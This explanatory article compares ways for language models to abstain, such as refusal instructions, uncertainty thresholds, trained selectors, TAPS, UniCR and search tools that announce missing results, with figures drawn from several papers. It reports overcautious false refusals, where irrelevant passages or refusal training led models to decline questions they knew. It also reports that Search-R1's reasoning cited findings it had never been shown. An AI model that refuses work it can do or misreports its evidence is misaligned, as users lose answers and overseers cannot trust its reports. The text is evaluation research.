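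### What a fair comparison requires

Both methods should run on the same model and the same questions. If the models differ, the result may only reflect a difference in the models' knowledge, as in *LatentRefusal*, which tested the instruction on a far larger model than it used for the uncertainty estimates.

The methods also need to be compared at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of a cautious model that answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, and a bolder one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all the questions, the cautious model gets about 5% right and 0.05% wrong, while the bolder one gets 72% right and 8% wrong. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the bolder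 one might also reach 99% accuracy if it gave only its most confident answers.

Each prompt gives an instructed model a single coverage, or share of questions answered, while an uncertainty threshold can be adjusted to change the coverage. If the instructed model answers 65 of 100 questions, the evaluator can compare those answers with the 65 that have the highest confidence under the uncertainty method.

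Finally, the results for unanswerable questions should be separate from those for answerable questions that the model gets wrong. Here are invented results for 100 questions:

| Questions refused | Instruction | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable (20) | 18 | 8 |
| Answerable, answer would be wrong (20) | 6 | 16 |
| Answerable, answer would be right (60) | 6 | 6 |
| Total (100) | 30 | 30 |

Both methods have a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of 23%. The instruction would suit a shop whose employees often ask for data that the table lacks, and the threshold would suit one where the model often writes faulty queries. If the system refused whenever either method did, it would refuse at least 18 of the unanswerable questions and withhold at least 16 of the wrong answers, but it might also refuse up to 12 questions that it would have answered correctly.

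### The quality of refusals and their number

A more cautious prompt can make a model refuse more questions without making it better at choosing which ones to refuse. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, propose the Refusal Index, which measures only how well the model chooses. The index compares two rankings of the questions, one by how likely the model is to refuse each question and the other by how likely it is to get it wrong. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

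A single reply does not reveal these chances, so the evaluator runs the questions twice. In the first pass the model may decline. In the second, a different prompt makes it answer the questions it declined. This produces the same four counts as the table of right and wrong answers, given and refused, in the first section. The calculation assumes that a hidden, normally distributed quantity lies behind each outcome. The model declines when one quantity passes a cutoff and errs when the other does. The evaluator finds the correlation ρ between the two quantities that best fits the four counts, and converts it into a rank correlation:

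Refusal Index = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2)

The system in that table has an index of about 0.76. Suppose a more cautious prompt makes it refuse 60 of every 100 questions instead of 35 and leaves the index unchanged. It would then give about 36.4 right answers and 3.6 wrong ones. Selective risk would fall from 20% to 9%, but only because the system would be refusing more questions under the same trade-off.

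This is roughly what happened when Pan and colleagues gave five open models four prompts that asked for different degrees of caution. Across the prompts, the standard deviation of the refusal rate averaged 39% of its mean, while that of the index averaged only 9%. The index was less stable for Gemma 3 12B, at 23%. For most of these now dated models, asking for caution increased the number of refusals without improving their quality.

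The index averaged 0.48 across five models on questions about facts from training, but 0.32 when the models had to work from passages that lacked the answer and 0.24 when the passages contradicted each other. These figures are hard to interpret because an unanswerable question has no right answer to grade in the second pass. The researchers therefore mixed the two passage-based sets half and half with ordinary factual questions.

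### An instruction and a threshold on the same model

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared several refusal methods on Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025. Each system received a required confidence τ of 65% or 85%. A right answer scored 1 − τ points, a wrong one −τ and a refusal 0, which is the confidence-target rule of Kalai and colleagues on a different scale.

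For instructed refusal, the prompt stated the threshold and told the model to give a short answer or output "IDK". For uncertainty-based refusal, the model always proposed an answer, and the software released it if P(True), the model's estimated probability that its answer was true, exceeded τ. The researchers tested this score with and without calibration on 500 labelled questions.

They also trained the model in two ways. Reinforcement learning taught it to choose between an answer and "IDK" itself. Separately, they trained a selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, to judge whether a proposed answer was right. The selector learned from 8,000 labelled answers to 2,000 questions and left the answering model unchanged. These are the results on 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, pooled over both thresholds:

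| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 79.4% | 42.9% | 45 | 34 |
| P(True) as it came | 71.0% | 35.7% | 46 | 25 |
| P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 16 | 5 |
| Trained to decline (one of four variants) | 31.0% | 25.7% | 23 | 8 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 26 | 4 |

The instruction and the uncalibrated score produced almost the same number of right answers, but the score let through nine fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. On 500 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, they again tied on right answers and the score let through about seven fewer wrong ones. Part of this gap may come from formatting, because empty or cut-off replies counted as errors under the instruction, but the software withheld them under the threshold.

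The selector also did much better than the model trained to decline, at nearly the same coverage. This comparison is less even, because reinforcement learning used only 504 questions and the results varied widely between runs. Terven and colleagues point out that their reward gives no information about the threshold τ when every reply to a question attempts an answer. Training compares those replies with each other, and raising τ lowers all their scores by the same amount.

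The paper's main result is that, compared with calibrated P(True), the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Most of the gain in coverage came from the 85% threshold, where calibrated P(True) released two answers out of 2,000. The 65% threshold gives a fairer test, since both methods answered about 40% of the questions. There the selector lowered the risk from 23.0% to 16.2%.

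The gain did not fully transfer to NQ-Open. The selector again beat calibrated P(True), with a risk of 43.0% at 9.5% coverage, compared with 63.6% at 10.7%. But far too many of its answers were wrong for thresholds of 65% and 85%, so it scored below a system that always refused. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.85 on TriviaQA. A large part of the problem was therefore probably the calibration, which the researchers had fitted on TriviaQA, and refitting it on labelled NQ-Open questions might fix it.

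Grading also played a part, because the researchers counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched a listed answer. When they reviewed a sample by hand, 40 of the 62 replies marked as errors were right. The sample was not random, so it does not give the overall error rate, but the true risks are probably lower than the table shows. After they corrected the reviewed labels, the selector's score on NQ-Open was too close to zero to tell whether it beat always refusing.

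A separate selector does not depend on how the model follows an instruction to refuse. With either method, though, a convincing false answer may look right to the model that judges it. Every test question had a reference answer, so the experiment did not test how well a selector handles questions that have none.

### Training for accuracy and refusing afterwards

Zhang and colleagues asked why models trained to refuse can beat a threshold. Their main example is TruthRL, a training method that scores a right answer 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer -1. Its prompt tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it is uncertain, so TruthRL combines instructed refusal with training.

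At a coverage c, they split the selective risk into parts:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. G_ans is the number of answers that training turned from wrong to right, minus the number it turned from right to wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of refused questions that the original model got wrong.

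For example, with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, r₀ on TriviaQA was about 39.8%. TruthRL's coverage c was 72.7%, so r₀/c was 54.7%. TruthRL had a G_ans of 6.1% and a G_dis of 86.2%, which gives a risk of 54.7 − 6.1 − 32.4 = 16.2%. Semantic entropy on the untrained model had a G_dis of 86.8%, but it could not change any answers, so its risk was 54.7 − 32.6 = 22.1%. TruthRL's risk was lower because it answered better, even though it chose its refusals slightly less well.

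The pattern held on average over three small models and three sets of factual questions. G_dis was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy, but only 59.5% for average token probability. However, the formula scores TruthRL's refusals using the original model's answers, so a refusal still counts as correct even if training taught the model the answer.

This led Zhang and colleagues to a method called TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The builder first trains the model with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so declining earns nothing. In use, the model answers every question, an estimator scores the answer, and the software withholds it if the score is below a threshold. The table shows the average selective risk when each system answers as many questions as the model trained to decline:

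| Training method that sets the coverage | Model trained to decline | Original model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning trains on example replies that state whether the model is sure, and UCPO is a variant of reinforcement learning. Semantic entropy on an untrained model beat two of the three methods. Against three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for refusing, TAPS with a probe had a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. That advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where it was about five percentage points. TAPS was slightly worse on the two older models.

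The more dependable advantage of refusing by estimated uncertainty is that it makes coverage, the share of questions the system answers, easier to control. Raising TruthRL's reward for refusing from −0.5 to 0.5 moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases, and each change required a new training run. With TAPS, the builder only has to move the threshold to change coverage.

However, training for accuracy can damage the uncertainty estimate. On TriviaQA, at the same coverage as R-Tuning, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's risk from 7.1% to 9.7% with semantic entropy as the estimate. With a probe refitted after training, the risk fell from 8.2% to 6.0%. A builder who trains the model should therefore also refit the estimator.

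Another experiment combined the two approaches directly by adding a probe to a Qwen3-8B model that TruthRL had already trained to decline. The combination performed about as well as TAPS on one question set. On the other two, it was sometimes better at low coverage and worse near TruthRL's own coverage. The probe can add refusals but can't undo the model's mistaken ones, because the model produces no answer when it declines.

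TAPS avoids that problem and does not depend on the wording of a refusal instruction, but it still lets through false answers that the estimator scores highly. All the questions had reference answers, so a builder who expects unanswerable ones would need another check, such as the answerability score in Wagner's two-threshold rule.

### Refusal training and uncertainty with retrieved passages

Many systems search a collection of documents and put the passages they find into the prompt. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied how many of these passages contained the answer. They used small open models, testing Llama models on English questions and Qwen models on Chinese ones.

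The researchers first compared nine uncertainty estimators. Four asked the model to state its confidence, and differed in whether the model gave its answer and confidence in the same turn and in how many answers it proposed. Three measured agreement among 16 samples, and two used how similar all the samples were to each other. They scored each estimator by the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25.

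On the English questions, simple agreement scored 0.127 without passages, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages and 0.026 with one relevant passage among ten (lower is better). Its estimates were least reliable when retrieval failed, which is when they are most needed. Stated confidence depended heavily on the prompt, with scores from 0.225 to 0.445 on the same questions without passages.

Irrelevant passages also caused false refusals. Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions that it usually answered correctly. With ten irrelevant passages it refused 35.5% of them, and when one of the ten passages was relevant it again refused none. Zhou and colleagues count these refusals as false because the model knew the answers, but they would be correct in a system that may answer only from its documents.

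Training did not reliably help. R-Tuning, which here taught the model to reply "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge, raised false refusals to 67.8% when the passages were irrelevant. Another method trained the model on questions with irrelevant passages, teaching it to give the right answer if it knew it and to refuse otherwise. This lowered false refusals to 27.0%. A third model, trained only with relevant passages and never taught to refuse, refused nothing.

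The researchers then added uncertainty estimates. The simple version refused whenever uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The other version worked in two stages:

1. The software estimates the model's uncertainty without the passages and again with them. Low uncertainty without them suggests that the model knows the answer, and a change between the two estimates indicates how the passages affect it.
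2. The software applies the refusal threshold only to questions that seem to be covered by neither the model's knowledge nor the passages.

With ten irrelevant passages, the results were as follows. Accuracy here is the share of replies that were right answers or proper refusals.

| Model | No threshold: accuracy / false refusals | Simple threshold | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% / 36% | 44% / 77% | 52% / 28% |
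| Trained with irrelevant passages | 62% / 27% | 67% / 46% | 73% / 18% |
| Trained with relevant passages | 40% / 0% | 68% / 24% | 70% / 11% |

Adding a simple threshold raised accuracy but also greatly increased false refusals, as expected when either the model or the threshold can trigger a refusal. The two-stage version was more accurate and had fewer false refusals than the simple threshold, because it could fall back on the model's own knowledge instead of refusing. The setting favours this design because all the passages are irrelevant, so ignoring them never loses useful information. The design also roughly doubles the sampling, since it needs samples with and without the passages.

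Adding a threshold after refusal training cannot undo all of the training's effects. With one relevant passage among ten, the original model was 86% accurate, compared with 79% for the model trained on irrelevant passages, which sometimes declined even though a passage contained the answer. Like plain instructed refusal, all these designs are also weak at catching false information that the model recalls with high confidence, because it is hard to distinguish from correct recall.

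### Merging several signals into one decision

UniCR, the system by Oehri and colleagues, combines signals before it makes any decision to refuse. It works in four steps:

1. The model generates an answer and, if the budget allows, a few more samples.
2. The software computes signals such as the token probabilities, the agreement among samples, how well retrieved passages support or contradict the answer, and whether the answer passes a check such as a test of generated code.
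3. A small model, by default a logistic regression trained on labelled questions, turns these signals into one probability that the answer is right.
4. The software releases the answer if the probability reaches a threshold. If it falls just short and the passages offer little support, the system may search once more. Otherwise it refuses and names the main reason, such as contradictory evidence.

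Suppose merging the signals, with invented weights, gives the log-odds of a right answer as −1 + 3 × agreement + 2 × support − 4 × contradiction, where each signal is between 0 and 1. If all samples agree and the passages fully support the answer, the log-odds are 4 and the probability is 98%. If all samples agree but the passages fully contradict the answer, the log-odds are −2 and the probability is 12%. Agreement alone would give both answers the same score. Merging can therefore catch a false answer that the model repeats every time, if evidence from outside the model counts against it.

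Oehri and colleagues report that UniCR lowered the average risk across all levels of coverage by 12% to 25% on question answering, compared with thresholds on entropy or token probability. They report an actual risk of 4.8% to 5.3% when the limit on selective risk was 5%. Leaving out agreement among samples reduced coverage at that limit by two to four percentage points, and leaving out test results for code reduced it by three to five. The paper gives only ranges, not full tables, and does not name the language models, so its results deserve little weight.

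The paper's conformal rule for setting the threshold also contains an error. As printed, a 5% tolerance sets the threshold so low that about 95% of the wrong answers in the calibration set would pass. Reversing the quantile would reduce that to about 5%, but it would not cap the share of delivered answers that are wrong. The paper's simpler rule makes more sense. It picks the threshold with the highest coverage whose selective risk on labelled questions stays within the limit, although this gives no guarantee for new questions.

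The basic design is still reasonable. A builder could also add the model's instructed refusal as another signal, so that a refusal would lower the estimated probability that the answer is right but wouldn't by itself determine whether the system refuses. If the system then chose to answer, the software would have to ask the model again without the instruction. Combining signals can't catch an error if every signal looks the same as it would for a right answer. In the shop, for example, a query for the average order instead of the average customer runs without an error message, and the model may write it in every sample.

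### When the model has to obey the detector

Another way to combine the methods is to have software detect the problem and let the model decide how to respond. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested this with search agents, which are language models that call a search tool, read the results and may search again. A search tool normally returns its best matches even if none of them contains the answer. The researchers changed the tool so that it could instead return a notice that it had found no reliable results.

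They took 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and removed the passages that held the answers. In one condition, a perfect detector triggered the announcement on all these questions. In another, a simple detector judged from the search scores whether a search had failed, with a limit of 5% on false alarms during calibration. They also tested an instruction in the system prompt to reply "unknown" without supporting evidence. The table shows how often each agent declined the unanswerable questions, averaged over the two sets:

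| Agent | Normal tool | Instruction only | Announcement, perfect detector | Announcement, simple detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 1% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% | 0% |

With the perfect detector, the two Qwen models and Haiku 4.5 declined far more often, and their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5% of the unanswerable questions. The announcement beat the instruction by 51 percentage points on average for these three models. This comparison favors the announcement, because the perfect detector supplied the correct verdict, whereas with the instruction the model had to work it out. With the simple detector, the three models declined 33% of the questions on average, compared with 32%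 with the instruction.

The two newest Claude models mostly answered from memory despite the announcement. They got 39% of these questions right and about 43% wrong, though the wrong answers include some that the automatic grading failed to recognise as right. In the shop, such answers would be guesses, because a model cannot know the orders from its training. Search-R1, an older small model trained to search with a reward only for right answers, almost never declined. In 72% of its wrong replies after an announcement, its reasoning reported a finding it had never been shown.

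The wording of the announcement also mattered. Averaged over Qwen3-8B and Haiku 4.5, the agents declined 70% of the questions after a bare code for "no result", 76% after an explanation, and 89% when the explanation also suggested another search or the reply "unknown". They declined only 24% when the tool returned its usual passages below a low-confidence warning, compared with 21% with the normal tool. An announcement therefore means the model does not have to detect the problem itself, but the model still has to act on a piece of text, which is also a weakness of instructed refusal.

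Better detectors also raised false alarms. When a language model judged whether the passages supported an answer, the tool returned a refusal to Qwen3-8B on 61% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 71% in the other, but also on 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. Chandradevan and colleagues note that after a false alarm, an agent that follows the tool loses its answer, whereas an agent that ignores the tool keeps it.

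A builder can avoid relying on the model to obey by having the software make the final decision. For example, the system could withhold the agent's answer if every search had ended in an announcement. This would have blocked the answers that Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave from memory, including the correct ones. It would not help when the detector misses the failure, and the simple detector raised no alarm on 84% of the unanswerable Natural Questions given to Qwen3-8B.
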